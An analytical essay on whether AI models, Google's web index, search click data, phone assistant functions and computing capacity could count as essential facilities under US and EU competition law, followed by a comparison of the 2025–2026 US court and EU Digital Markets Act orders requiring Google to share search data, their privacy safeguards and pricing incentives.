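A dispute about an app for charging electric cars produced a more lenient test. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The authority had tried to fit the case to the *Bronner* conditions. Castillo de la Torre (2025) points out in *Android Auto (C-233/23)* that it treated Android Auto as indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative. This reasoning was strained, because *Bronner* had rejected inconvenience as a reason to find something indispensable.

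The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) avoided the difficulty by dropping the condition for platforms that a dominant company has developed for others to use as well as itself. For these, a court asks:

1. Did the company develop the platform with a view to letting other companies use it?
2. Would access make the applicant's product more attractive to consumers?
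3. Could the refusal hinder competition, even if the applicant and its competitors are still growing?
4. Is there no security or technical reason that justifies the refusal?

If the answers favour the applicant, the company may have to do new technical work within a reasonable time to connect the applicant's product, but it can charge a fee that reflects the cost and leaves it an appropriate benefit. In Google's case, the Italian court that had asked for the ruling then upheld the fine. It found Google's security arguments unconvincing, partly because an internal document suggested that the refusal was a policy choice.

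*A Landmark Judgment* criticises the new test for being unclear about which platforms it covers. Almost every digital platform relies on outside companies at some point, so *Bronner* may hardly apply to platforms any more. A company that keeps its platform entirely closed, as Apple did when the first iPhone had no outside apps, may also get more legal protection than one that opened its platform to some outsiders.

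### A leading model

Many companies build products on an AI model they don't own. Their software sends requests to the model through an API, a connection that its developer provides for a fee. Suppose a company sells a medical answer system that runs on a leading model. The model's developer then launches a competing product and cuts off the company's access to the API.

A US claim would fail on the first two questions. In Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), the antitrust lawyer John Taladay explains that American courts usually look for a market share above 70% before they find monopoly power and almost never find it below 50%. The market for direct access to models is about as concentrated as one with five equal-sized firms. ChatGPT has a much higher share of chatbot use, but that is a different market. The medical company couldn't train a frontier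 model itself, but it could buy access to a competing one or run an open-weight model. The remaining questions favour the company. The developer has refused access that it could easily provide, sells the same service to thousands of others and had supplied this customer voluntarily. It also helps the company that no US regulator can order the developer to resume supply.

In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, complained about the short notice but kept operating by promoting Google's Gemini and buying what Claude capacity it could from other providers. Losing direct access hurt Windsurf, but Claude was not indispensable to it.

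In the EU, substitutes also defeat a *Bronner* claim. The *Android Auto* test is more favourable to companies seeking access, because a developer offers an API so that other companies will build on it. If a model developer became dominant, it might have to give a competing app access to its model even if the app could run on another. No model developer is currently dominant, so none has this duty.

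A rival laboratory that wanted to use the leader's model would have a weaker claim than the medical company, because it would be asking for what it was in business to build. MCI did the same when it asked to use lines between cities.

### The web index and user-side data

Google's web index looks more like an essential facility. A US court has found that Google has a monopoly in general search, though the case was about its exclusive contracts, not essential facilities. The main dispute would be over whether competitors can duplicate the index. Microsoft has its own large index, and even the failed search engine Neeva built one. This probably defeats a *Bronner* claim, since Bing shows that a company of Google's size can build an index. A small developer's lack of money would help its claim no more than *Der Standard*'s did. The US test leaves more room for argument, because a court could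 decide that a new competitor can't reasonably be expected to make an effort on Microsoft's scale.

Publishers could unintentionally strengthen the case that Google's index is an essential facility. Many popular websites admit Google's crawler but restrict those of AI companies. If enough sites do this, a rival won't be able to build a comparable index at any price. That would be much better evidence than high costs.

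The other questions depend on what the rival wants. Google supplies search results to some other companies and lets developers using the Gemini API ground the model's answers in Google Search. A rival that wanted the same results for its own model could point to those sales, both to satisfy *Trinko* and to argue that Google had opened a platform to outsiders. If it wanted a copy of the whole index, it would be asking for something Google built for itself and doesn't sell.

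User-side data are harder to duplicate than an index. A company can pay for crawlers and storage, but it needs users to generate records of billions of searches. The court in the Google case found that even Microsoft is many years behind, so the question of duplication in the US test probably favours the rival.

The claim is also harder to make under *Trinko*, because Google does not sell its click records. They resemble the network parts that, in Scalia's words, existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". Supplying them is also harder than connecting two telephone networks, because searches can reveal illnesses, debts and other secrets. Google would first have to remove identifying details, and the rare queries that are most valuable to a rival are also the most likely to identify someone.

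Under *Bronner*, the result depends on whether a rival could compete effectively without the data, and the evidence on this conflicts. The US court thought that the lack of data had kept rivals weak, but Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. A European judge who accepted that estimate could hardly call the data indispensable to Bing, though they might still be indispensable to a new company with almost no users.

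### Phone functions and computing capacity

Of the five candidates, a phone's assistant functions fit *Android Auto* best. In that case, the Italian authority followed an earlier European Commission decision and assessed Google's position in the market for phone operating systems that manufacturers can license, which excludes Apple's. Google developed Android for other companies' apps. A wake word, a home-button shortcut and permission to read the screen would make a rival assistant more attractive, though ChatGPT's success shows that they aren't indispensable. Security is a more serious issue than it was for the charging app in that case, but Google already gives Gemini the same access, so it would have to explain why no safeguards could make a rival's assistant acceptable. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to open these functions, so in Europe a claim under *Android Auto*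 matters mainly as a fallback.

In the United States, the claim would probably fail on market definition. Guggenberger applies the *MCI* questions to Apple's app store and argues that distributing apps on iPhones is a market of its own, because most people use only one kind of phone, ordinary users can't easily install apps any other way, and a price rise of 5–10% wouldn't make users or app developers switch to Android. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought an essential-facilities claim against Apple on similar grounds. A federal judge rejected it in September 2021, some months after Guggenberger's article appeared. She defined the market as digital mobile gaming transactions instead, and found that Epic hadn't proved Apple to be a monopolist there. The maker of a rival assistant would first have to persuade a judge that each phone system is a separate market, and then explain why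 a company must share functions it has never sold.

Computing capacity is the weakest candidate for an essential facility. Stucke and Ezrachi report that in 2024 Nvidia supplied most of the processors for AI, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled the leading cloud platforms. Nvidia may well be a monopolist, but it sells to anyone who can pay, including companies that compete with one another, and a long waiting list does not amount to a refusal to supply. A developer that one cloud company turns away can try the others.

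Computing capacity is also harder to share than a web index. If a data centre has 100,000 processors in constant use and a court gives 10,000 of them to a rival, existing users lose them. The 1977 stadium ruling excused an owner from sharing a facility if doing so would prevent it from serving its own customers adequately. A claim would be stronger if one company controlled most of the available capacity and left processors idle while refusing a competitor access.

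| Candidate | US test | EU tests | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading model, through an API | Fails | Fails for now | Customers can turn to several good substitutes, and no supplier is dominant |
| Web index | Arguable | Probably fails *Bronner*; *Android Auto* unclear | Microsoft has built a second large index |
| User-side data | Probably fails | *Bronner* unclear | Google doesn't sell the data, and the evidence on how much rivals need them conflicts |
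| Phone's assistant functions | Probably fails | Probably passes *Android Auto* | Google developed Android for other companies' apps |
| Computing capacity | Fails | Fails | Several companies sell it, and capacity in use is unavailable to others |

### How a leading model could qualify despite its substitutes

Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, expects disputes over access if the market tips towards one closed model that other businesses need, but not while they have viable alternatives. On this view, the most capable general models are the most likely to cause disputes, since more companies can build specialised or less capable ones. That forecast seems right, but a model can have close substitutes for most customers and none for a particular group, and courts consider the substitutes available to customers in the market they have defined.

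Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a company could profitably raise its price by 5% or 10%. Let $m$ be the company's margin as a share of its price, $t$ the proportional price rise and $L$ the share of sales it would lose. Each remaining sale now earns $m+t$ instead of $m$, so the rise pays off if $(m+t)(1-L) > m$, or

$$L < \frac{t}{m+t}$$

If a model's developer earns a margin of 60% on API sales, a 5% price rise is profitable only if it loses less than 7.7% of those sales. Developers of simple apps can switch models quickly, so the loss would probably be larger, and the market must then include the substitutes. A hospital supplier that has spent two years getting regulators to approve a product built on one model might not switch at all. If the model's developer can charge such customers a separate price, they could form a market of their own. A well-known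 flaw in the test is that a monopolist that has already raised its price as far as it profitably can will lose many customers if it raises the price again, so its product will seem to have good substitutes.

Businesses that have built their tests, tools and staff training around one AI model could cite the *IMS Health* ruling to argue that the cost of switching makes the model indispensable. In that case, German drug companies had helped design the sales map and had adapted their own systems to it, and the EU court said that the cost of changing to another map was relevant to whether this one was indispensable. The businesses' argument would be weaker if software could quickly convert their work for another model.

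Substitutes could also exist but be unavailable to the company that needs them. If four developers had equally good models and each refused to supply anyone who competes with its own products, none of them would be a monopolist, so a claim against any one would fail. If they had agreed on the policy, the case would resemble *Terminal Railroad*, in which the railroads acted together. Without an agreement, US law offers the excluded company very little recourse. EU law recognises collective dominance, but it is hard to prove in a market where products and prices change every few months.

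The most realistic route is probably the *Android Auto* judgment. EU courts presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant unless there are exceptional circumstances. A developer with 55% of API sales could therefore be dominant even if the other 45% went to models almost as good. It would then have to justify cutting off a competing app, even if the app could use another model. Zapata Sevilla argued in 2024, before that judgment, for a strict standard on access to models, so that large technology companies keep investing while the market is still open. A court that shared this concern could reach a similar result under the new test by being reluctant to find dominance or by accepting more justifications for a refusal.

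### Would a monopolist refuse?

Critics of the essential facilities doctrine have long argued that a monopolist usually has no reason to shut rivals out of a neighbouring market. Suppose people will pay $10 a month for an answer system, and competing companies can supply everything except the web index for $6. The index's owner can charge those companies $4 and collect the whole profit. If it replaced them with its own answer system at the same $6 cost, it would still earn $4.

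Guggenberger replies that this holds only under conditions that are rare in digital markets. For example, an answer system may also earn money from advertising, and the owner of the index may not know how large a share it could demand. The answer system also collects user data that the owner could use to improve its search engine. Both points apply to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. A successful answer system might also replace the search engine.

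Refusing access isn't always anticompetitive, since a company may be turning away a customer that is a security risk or has copied its product. The legal scholar Thomas Nachbar objects in *Essential Digital Facilities* that the essential facilities doctrine distracts courts from asking whether the company did anything anticompetitive. He would treat access as a remedy for unlawful conduct, not as a separate ground for liability. In the same collection, Erik Hovenkamp suggests that courts treat platforms' refusals more like tying and ask whether the company is using one dominant product to shut out competitors to another of its products. Under that approach, a court would pay less attention to whether a model or index is essential and more to why its owner cut off a rival.

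### Investment, prices and entrenchment

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court worried mainly that forced sharing discourages investment, both by the owner and by rivals who can use its facility instead of building their own. Guggenberger answers that access terms can allow the owner a good return. Critics also commonly argue that wrongly ordering access does more lasting harm than wrongly refusing to order it, because markets eventually correct a court's failure to act but can't correct a bad order. Guggenberger sees no evidence for this difference, since a monopoly may also last for decades.

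A good return on a successful project has to cover the cost of failed ones. Suppose a training project costs $2 billion and has a one-in-four chance of producing a leading model. Investors break even only if a success earns $8 billion. A judge looking at the successful company's $2 billion in costs might think $2.5 billion in access fees generous. If investors expected to earn at most that much, the project would bring in about $0.6 billion on average, and they would not fund it. But if the fees preserve the owner's full monopoly profit, access does little to help rivals compete.

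The objection is therefore strong for frontier models, which are very expensive to build and may fall short of expectations. It is weaker for click records, which Google collects while running a search engine it would run anyway, and probably weakest for a home-button shortcut. The danger that rivals will stop investing is greatest for the web index, since a company that can rent Google's index cheaply has little reason to build another.

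Courts may also be poor at setting the terms of access. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that enforced sharing would require courts to act as central planners, and quoted the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's view that no court should impose a duty it cannot adequately supervise. Guggenberger replies that where there is no competition, there is no reliable market price for a court to get wrong. Judges already handle technical cases about securities and pollution, and they can ask a specialised agency for help. In *Otter Tail*, a federal agency already regulated electricity prices. Another solution is the one used in *Terminal Railroad*, where the court left the owners and the other railroads to negotiate under the threat of a break-up.

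That threat didn't end the dispute, which returned to the Supreme Court three more times by 1924. Access to an AI model would be harder to supervise than access to a bridge. A developer could charge a fair price and still give a rival slower responses, an older version of the model or a low limit on requests. By the time a judge ruled on one version, the developer might have replaced it twice. Guggenberger argues that refusing access takes as much understanding of the market as granting it. This may be true of the first decision, but refusing access can end the court's involvement, whereas granting it may require the court to supervise the parties for years. An agency with technical staff is better suited to that work.

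Vagueness makes these problems worse. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* criticises the *MCI* test as circular, because a court must already believe that a facility is essential before it can apply the four elements meant to show this. Guggenberger defends the flexibility as useful in fast-changing markets, and suggests that lawmakers could add numerical thresholds like those in merger policy. With a threshold based on market share, AI model developers would at least know when the doctrine might apply to them, but the threshold would not show whether customers could manage without the model.

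Guggenberger accepts part of the third objection, that sharing a facility can entrench its owner. The traditional doctrine opens the neighbouring market but leaves the monopoly over the facility in place, so it is a second-best remedy where a break-up could restore competition. But he compares the doctrine to a progressive tax, because it limits only the monopolist's profits and does not burden small competitors. A government can also combine the doctrine with a rule that keeps the owner out of the neighbouring market.

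The comparison with a tax leaves out the effect on companies that might have built a second facility. If twenty answer systems rent Google's index on good terms, a new index has to win customers who already have what they need. Google also gains steady income and keeps control over which pages the index contains. But some of the twenty might grow large enough to build their own, which they could never have done if Google had shut them out at the start. An access order would make that more likely if it gave newcomers cheap access for a few years and then raised the price.

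### Rights for competitors

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* describes the doctrine as sometimes requiring a vertically integrated monopolist to share an input with someone operating in a related market. Readers who want to check an answer and researchers who want to test a model for political bias don't operate in a related market, so the doctrine gives them no claim of their own, though they can benefit if a competitor wins access.

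An access order could even make AI assistants less independent of one another. Suppose a court opened Google's index to seven new assistants, and the three existing ones switched to it from their own indexes to save money. If this raised the correlation between the assistants' errors from 0.3 to 0.56, the effective number of independent assistants would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. Users would have ten assistants instead of three, but slightly less independent checking. The actual change in correlation could be much smaller, but a court applying any of these tests would have no reason to consider it.

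Accuracy isn't an element either. An assistant that used Google's index under a court order could retrieve the same outdated page about SpaceX and repeat its mistake, and Google would still have complied in full. The test in *Android Auto* includes whether access would make a product more attractive to consumers, which is the closest any of the tests comes to considering the quality of answers. An assistant that flatters its users and agrees with their politics could meet that standard as easily as one that corrects them.

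## Compelled access to search data, web indexes and models

Google already faces two orders to share search assets with its competitors, and neither relies on the essential-facilities doctrine. In the United States, Judge Mehta's final judgment of December 2025 is a remedy for Google's illegal monopoly. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share search data with rivals, even if no court has found that it broke competition law. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision that specifies how Google must do this. The Commission explained in a press release that such decisions don't carry fines because they only clarify an existing duty (European Commission, 2026).

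### What each order requires

Mehta's judgment requires Google to give "qualified competitors" a one-time snapshot of parts of its web index. His September 2025 opinion limited the snapshot to a list of page addresses and a few facts about each page, such as when Google last crawled it and whether it looks like spam, so a competitor would still have to fetch the pages itself. Google must also share some of the user-side data it uses to improve its results.

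Google must also syndicate its search results and text ads for five years, which means supplying them for a competitor to show as part of its own service. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) explains that syndication should let competitors offer good results while they build their own search engines. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and the limit falls after that. Neeva, the failed search engine that could answer 60% of queries itself, could have used Google's results for the other 40%.

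The EU decision goes much further on user-side data. Google must share what people typed, which results they saw and where on the page, what they clicked, and roughly how long they spent on each result. It must send the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Each recipient can get the data for up to five years. The decision doesn't require Google to share its index or syndicate its results.

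| Term | US judgment | EU decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web index | One snapshot of parts of it | Not included |
| User-side data | Selected data | Detailed data in daily batches, for up to five years |
| Search results and ads | Syndication for five years | Not included |
| AI companies | Eligible if they plan to invest and compete in or with the search market | Eligible if their chatbots have search functions |
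| Payment | Compensation for data; syndication on terms no worse than in Google's existing contracts | The extra cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Oversight | The court and government plaintiffs, with advice from a Technical Committee | The Commission, with independent audits of recipients |

Google argued that chatbots fall outside the EU rule because they are virtual assistants, not search engines. It said, for example, that they can't handle queries from people who type a website's name to get to it. The Commission replied that chatbots can supply such links, and that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages works like any other search engine. Developers may use Google's data to improve that part, for example to help a chatbot find a current page about SpaceX, but may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, including the one that writes the chatbot's answers.

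Google must include data from AI Overviews and AI Mode, though only the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission considers Gemini another way into Google Search, but has left the sharing of Gemini's data to further talks.

The two systems also differ in who decides which companies qualify. In the United States, the Technical Committee advises the government on possible recipients and recommends security and privacy standards. In the EU, Google checks applicants against the Commission's criteria, which include whether a high-risk foreign government controls them. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* argues that public authorities, not Google, should make that judgment because they have access to intelligence and diplomatic channels. Google also has an interest in turning competitors away.

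An applicant in the EU needs at least 50,000 monthly users there. It must also either have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Read literally, the second condition would exclude an established company that is new to search. Apple, for example, would have to run a search engine in the EU for two years before it could get Google's data.

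### Why Google's earlier dataset found only one customer

Google has offered search data in Europe since March 2024. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) describes the terms. Customers received a file every three months, with data that were 4.5 months old on average, at an indicative price of €1.6–9.9 million for all the countries covered. Google did not accept AI chatbot providers as customers. By the time of the Commission's decision, Google had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

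The main problem was Google's privacy filter, which left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in exactly the same text within 13 months. A second filter left out results that fewer than five users had seen. By Google's own figures, the two filters removed 90–100% of unique queries (counting each wording once) and 30–40% of all searches.

A simple model shows why the two figures differ so much. Suppose that a share $1/x$ of all wordings are typed at least $x$ times, up to a maximum of $N$ times, and that every search comes from a different user. A threshold of 30 then removes 29 out of 30 wordings, or 97%. The share of searches it removes is

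$$\frac{H_{30}-1}{H_N},\qquad H_m = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$$

which is 31% if $N$ is 10,000. Google's dataset could therefore contain about 30 billion rows per quarter and still leave out nearly all the rare queries. Those are the queries for which a small search engine has the least data of its own.

### How anonymisation trades privacy against usefulness

Under the Commission's method, Google must divide each query into words and items such as names, addresses and phone numbers, then remove searches that contain rare terms or are unusually long. The method does not require many people to have typed the same query. If only 20 people search for "tenant rights damp basement Ghent", Google's old filter would leave the query out, but the new one could keep it because many people use each of the words.

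This makes the data much more useful, but as Wolters Kluwer points out, common words can still form a combination that only one person has ever typed. A list of 50,000 permitted words allows about 6 billion billion four-word queries. A search that combines a small village, an unusual job and a divorce could reveal its author to a neighbour, even though none of the words is rare.

The European Commission also requires Google to put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Its April draft had set the minimum at 50. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. If a group is too small, Google must make the location less precise or leave out the search. Larger groups make it harder to identify people from these details, but they don't protect someone whose query reveals who they are.

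A series of searches can identify a person even when no single search does. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, and journalists identified some of the users by reading their searches in order. The EU decision therefore lets Google link at most three related queries. Rivals can still learn from the linked queries. If people who type "jaguar" often search for a car dealer next, they probably meant the car. Google must also remove the exact time of each search, because someone with another timed record of the same person's activity could match the two.

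Removing the addresses of ads also protects privacy, but it can make the remaining clicks misleading. PPC Land reports the Commission's example of "odm", which can refer to hockey or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70% of users click a hockey ad, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% a link about manufacturers. Then 80% of users want hockey, but it gets only a third of the clicks on ordinary links. Under the decision, rivals won't learn that the ad was about hockey, but they will learn that most users clicked an ad, so they will at least know not to rely on the remaining clicks.

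Contracts are meant to deal with the privacy risk that remains. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and may not combine them with other data. They must also pass an independent audit before they get access, another within six months and then one every year. Google argues that the data must be anonymous before they leave the company, since a contract can't make an identifiable person anonymous. It also points out that rival search engines have records of many of the same users, and that nobody could reliably detect a recipient that secretly matched the two sets.

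The Commission replies that the law requires Google to protect the people who searched, not everyone they searched for. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide who searched but not Mbappé's name. The Commission also says the law allows contracts to reduce a risk that technical measures have already made small. Using contracts this way is a reasonable way to keep the data useful, but it protects less against theft than against misuse by recipients, because a recipient can lose access after an audit, while nobody can recall data that a thief has published.

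In April 2026, Google said its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the draft rules. The Commission later removed exact times from the data and raised the minimum group size twentyfold, so it should be harder to identify users in the final dataset. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) called the draft an important first step but suggested improving its approach to anonymisation.

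Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. This would protect users better, but a search about a rare side effect might become a search about a common one, and a rival would then link the clicks to the wrong query. In June, Google asked for 60 days to develop another method with a privacy panel, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because it had a six-month legal deadline. More testing would have been useful, but Google had known since 2024 that the Commission considered its method inadequate.

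The public consultation is weak evidence of how widely others shared Google's concerns, because Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about it and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Their privacy arguments may still be right, and the Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

### Why cost-based prices give Google a reason to delay

Google had based its earlier prices partly on what similar data sell for. The Commission's decision limits Google to charging the extra cost of preparing, storing and delivering the data, plus a return on the extra capital this requires. Google can't normally charge for collecting the data, since it already collects them to run its own search engine. It may add a further margin in exceptional cases, for example if the recipient is a very large search engine.

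Wolters Kluwer compares requiring Google to share search data with licensing patents that every manufacturer needs to follow a technical standard. The owner of such a patent earns money from each licence, so the main danger is that it will charge too much. Google will earn very little from sharing search data and could lose users to the recipients. The main danger is therefore that it will deliver the data late or make them less useful.

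Suppose Google needs €10 million in extra capital to provide access and is allowed to earn 8% on it, or €0.8 million a year. If better competitors would cost Google €10 million a year in profits, each month of delay is worth about €0.77 million to it, after subtracting the return it forgoes. A higher access price would reduce the incentive to delay, but to remove it, the price would have to cover Google's lost profits. Rivals may be unable to pay that much, for the same reason they can't outbid Google for defaults. Cheap access therefore needs close supervision to prevent delays.

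Google was slow to supply data even during the Commission's inquiry. The Commission asked for one week of Irish search data in March 2025 but didn't get access until July 1. It found inconsistencies and received a new dataset in September, but problems remained in the accompanying statistics. Such data may be difficult to prepare, but Google also had less reason to hurry than a company that wanted to sell them.

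Under the decision, Google has until January 2027 to finalise its prices, and then 10 days to give access to each recipient that has signed a licence and accepted the price. Wolters Kluwer notes that the price deadline can slip and that recipients have no right to temporary access in the meantime. An interim price, with a refund or extra payment once the final price is known, would reduce Google's benefit from delay. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can also open separate proceedings and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

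Even cost-based prices can favour large recipients, because recipients share the recurring common costs equally. If five recipients shared costs of €5 million a year, each would pay €1 million. That is €20 per user for a search engine with 50,000 users, but one cent per user for a chatbot with 100 million. The Commission expects some recipients to offer better syndication to smaller search engines, which may be a cheaper way for those engines to benefit.

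### The legal challenges

MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's main argument in its appeal of Mehta's ruling: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." If Google wins on that point, its duties to share data and syndicate results will end too.

Google also argues that the duties go too far even if it broke the law. It says Mehta should have worked out how much business its contracts took from rivals and restored only that. The US Department of Justice replies that nobody can reliably reconstruct more than a decade of competition that didn't happen, and that the company that broke the law should bear the uncertainty. It cites the Microsoft case, in which the same appeals court refused to require such a reconstruction. Under the standard Mehta used, a more drastic remedy needs stronger evidence that the illegal conduct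 helped preserve the monopoly.

The government's position on this point is persuasive, since a company could otherwise benefit from having suppressed competition for so long that no evidence of the alternative exists. It is less certain that the data will help much. Allcott and colleagues estimate a small effect on Bing, but Mehta's findings suggest the data could help more. He found that Bing's results are now almost as good as Google's on Windows desktops, where Microsoft's browser sends it many queries. He also found that even a small amount of data can noticeably improve a search engine that has very little, so a newcomer may benefit more than Bing.

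In the US case, Google also objects to sharing data with AI companies, because the original trial was not about their products. The government answers that Google itself proposed applying the ban on exclusive contracts to generative AI. Mehta also heard evidence that chatbots with web access do much the same job as search engines and could threaten Google's dominance.

An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a court order like this one. In January 2026, Google asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing and syndication duties during its appeal, and it is unclear whether those duties are currently in force. The judgment was still being carried out in late October. At that time, Google told the trial court that the government was demanding measures beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'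 For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear argument as early as December 9, 2026. The appeals court had set no date by October 21.

Google challenged the EU decision in September 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's complaint that it must share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization". *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Google also objects to sharing the data without users' knowledge or consent. Google has asked the EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order while it considers the case, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). The Commission's deadlines still apply unless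 the court suspends the order.

In the EU proceedings, Google also said that rivals could use the data to copy its algorithms and benefit from its investment without sharing the cost. The Commission answered that Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, and that recipients may not use the data to reproduce Google's results systematically. The US Department of Justice quotes a remark by a former Google chief scientist that also weakens the objection: "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data."

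### Equal treatment for companies that buy access to models

Neither order gives competitors a right to use Google's AI models. The main idea of a proposal called "Neutral Inference" is that a developer should treat all businesses that buy access to its model equally, including those that may compete with it, much as network neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all websites equally. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer.

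Equal treatment would have to cover more than price to protect a medical answer system that competes with the developer's own product. The competitor would also need the same versions of the model at the same time, similar response speeds and usage limits, and the same notice of changes. The developer could still refuse a customer that misused the model, but would have to apply the same safety rules to its own products. Customers can test some of these terms fairly easily, such as response speed, but they can't easily tell whether the developer's own product gets a better version of the model.

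Equal prices may not protect competitors, because a developer that charges its own product is only moving money between its departments. Suppose a developer charges everyone 2 cents for an answer that costs it 0.4 cents to produce. A competitor whose users each ask 500 questions a month pays $10 per user. If it also has $3 per user in other monthly costs and charges each user $12 a month, it loses $1 per user. The developer's own assistant, with the same subscription price and other costs, also loses $1 on paper. But the 500 answers cost the developer only $2, so it earns $7 per user.

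Lawyers call this a margin squeeze. EU courts treat it as a possible abuse by a dominant company, while the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it isn't illegal in itself if the company has no duty to supply its competitor. An effective equal-treatment rule would need to include a test of whether the developer's own product could make a profit at the price competitors pay.

A rule requiring equal treatment of customers is easier to justify for a developer with market power than for every company that sells access to a model. A small developer might offer one customer early access in return for help with testing, and banning such deals could make it harder for the developer to compete with the leaders. Equal treatment also intrudes less on a developer's business than forced access, since a company that sells to nobody would not have to start.

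For users, equal treatment would protect competition between apps that share a model. One medical app could search a hospital's guidelines while another searched recent studies, and each could give the model its own standing instructions. But both would have any mistakes that came from the model's training, and the model's developer could change both apps' answers at once.

### Separate brands and separate sources

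When an assistant uses syndicated results, Google decides which pages it receives, even if the assistant has its own name and model. Mehta's 40% limit helps because it forces competitors to find most of their results elsewhere.

Suppose Google and a competitor each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. They make the same mistakes when the competitor uses Google's syndicated results, and independent mistakes otherwise. If the competitor uses Google's results for a random 40% of questions, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions, and comparing their answers reveals 54% of Google's errors. Without syndication, the comparison would reveal 90%.

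In practice, a competitor will use Google for the queries its own search handles worst, which are often rare ones. If Google's error rate is 19% for those 40% of queries and 4% for the others, the average is still 10%, but comparing the two services reveals only 23% of Google's errors. So even with a limit on how many queries a competitor can send to Google, users can lack a second source for the questions where they need one most. The competitor could at least tell users which results come from Google.

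Data that help a competitor build its own index can do more for epistemic independence, because once the competitor has one, Google can't remove a page from both services with a single decision. The US snapshot lists addresses to crawl, and the EU data will show rivals which pages people see and click on Google but can't find in the rivals' own indexes. PPC Land reports that one unnamed company is building a search engine meant to answer about 80% of its queries from its own index.

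However, finding a page's address doesn't give a competitor permission to copy the page, and neither order requires websites to stop blocking competitors' crawlers.

A competitor that learns from Google's click data may also come to rank pages much as Google does. Suppose it estimates the quality of each page by combining Google's data with its own. The errors in the two sets are independent, and those in its own have a variance $v$ times as large. To make its estimate as accurate as possible, it should give Google's data a weight of $v/(1+v)$. The correlation between its errors and those in Google's data is then

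$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{1+v}}$$

If the competitor has one-ninth as much data as Google, $v$ is about 9 and the correlation is 0.95. The correlation falls to 0.71 if the competitor gathers as much data as Google. So the companies that need Google's data most will also copy the most errors from it. They can reduce this problem by using other evidence, such as expert ratings, and by including pages that Google's users rarely see.

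Competitors that use shared search data still have more control over their rankings than they would with syndicated results. If Google lowers a newspaper's ranking, assistants that use Google's syndicated results will immediately reflect the change. A competitor with its own index can keep the newspaper's ranking unchanged, although the data it receives from Google will gradually reflect the change as fewer Google users see and click on the newspaper's pages. The competitor might also notice the change, because the EU data include where each result appeared.

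Time limits on access also affect whether new search engines become independent. After five years of receiving data, a search engine could have enough users to rely mostly on its own records, or it could still depend on a supply that is about to end. The US limit on syndication shrinks every year, which pushes competitors towards independence. The EU decision has no similar schedule for reducing the use of Google's data, so the Commission could ask recipients to report how many of their results come from their own index. A recipient that still got nearly all its results from another company after four years would have done little to give users an independent source, even if it had improved its design.

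## Breaking up firms, limiting mergers and building public alternatives

Under both access orders, Google keeps its search assets and still competes with the companies it has to supply, so regulators have to keep checking whether it delivers on time and in full. Separation aims to make most of that checking unnecessary by putting the web index and the AI assistant under different owners, so that the index's owner has no assistant of its own to favour.

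Suppose an index owner earns $f$ a year for each user of a rival assistant that rents the index, and $a$ for each user of its own assistant. It quietly gives the rival slower and older results, and some of the rival's users leave. If a share $d$ of them move to the owner's assistant, the owner gains whenever

$$d\,a > f$$

If $f$ is $1 and $a$ is $10, the owner profits from bad service when more than a tenth of the departing users move to its assistant. A rule against bad service doesn't change those amounts, but it adds the risk of a fine. After a separation, the index company no longer earns anything from an assistant, so it loses $1 for every user who leaves.

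The AT&T break-up followed this logic. AT&T's local telephone companies had a reason to give MCI, a long-distance rival, poor connections. In 1984 AT&T gave up the local companies under a settlement with the government. The settlement also kept them out of long-distance service so that the incentive couldn't return. The UK tried a milder version in 2005, when BT agreed to run its local network as a division called Openreach and to serve rivals on the same terms as its own retail business. But BT still owned both the network and the retail business, and profited when rivals did badly. In 2017 it agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company within the group.

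Separation also has drawbacks. An index and an assistant may improve faster when one company develops them together, and two companies may each add a profit margin. The index's new owner could accept money from one assistant's developer to give rival assistants worse service, so a separation order may need to ban such deals. Separation also leaves users with the same number of indexes.

### Why US courts refused to break up Google

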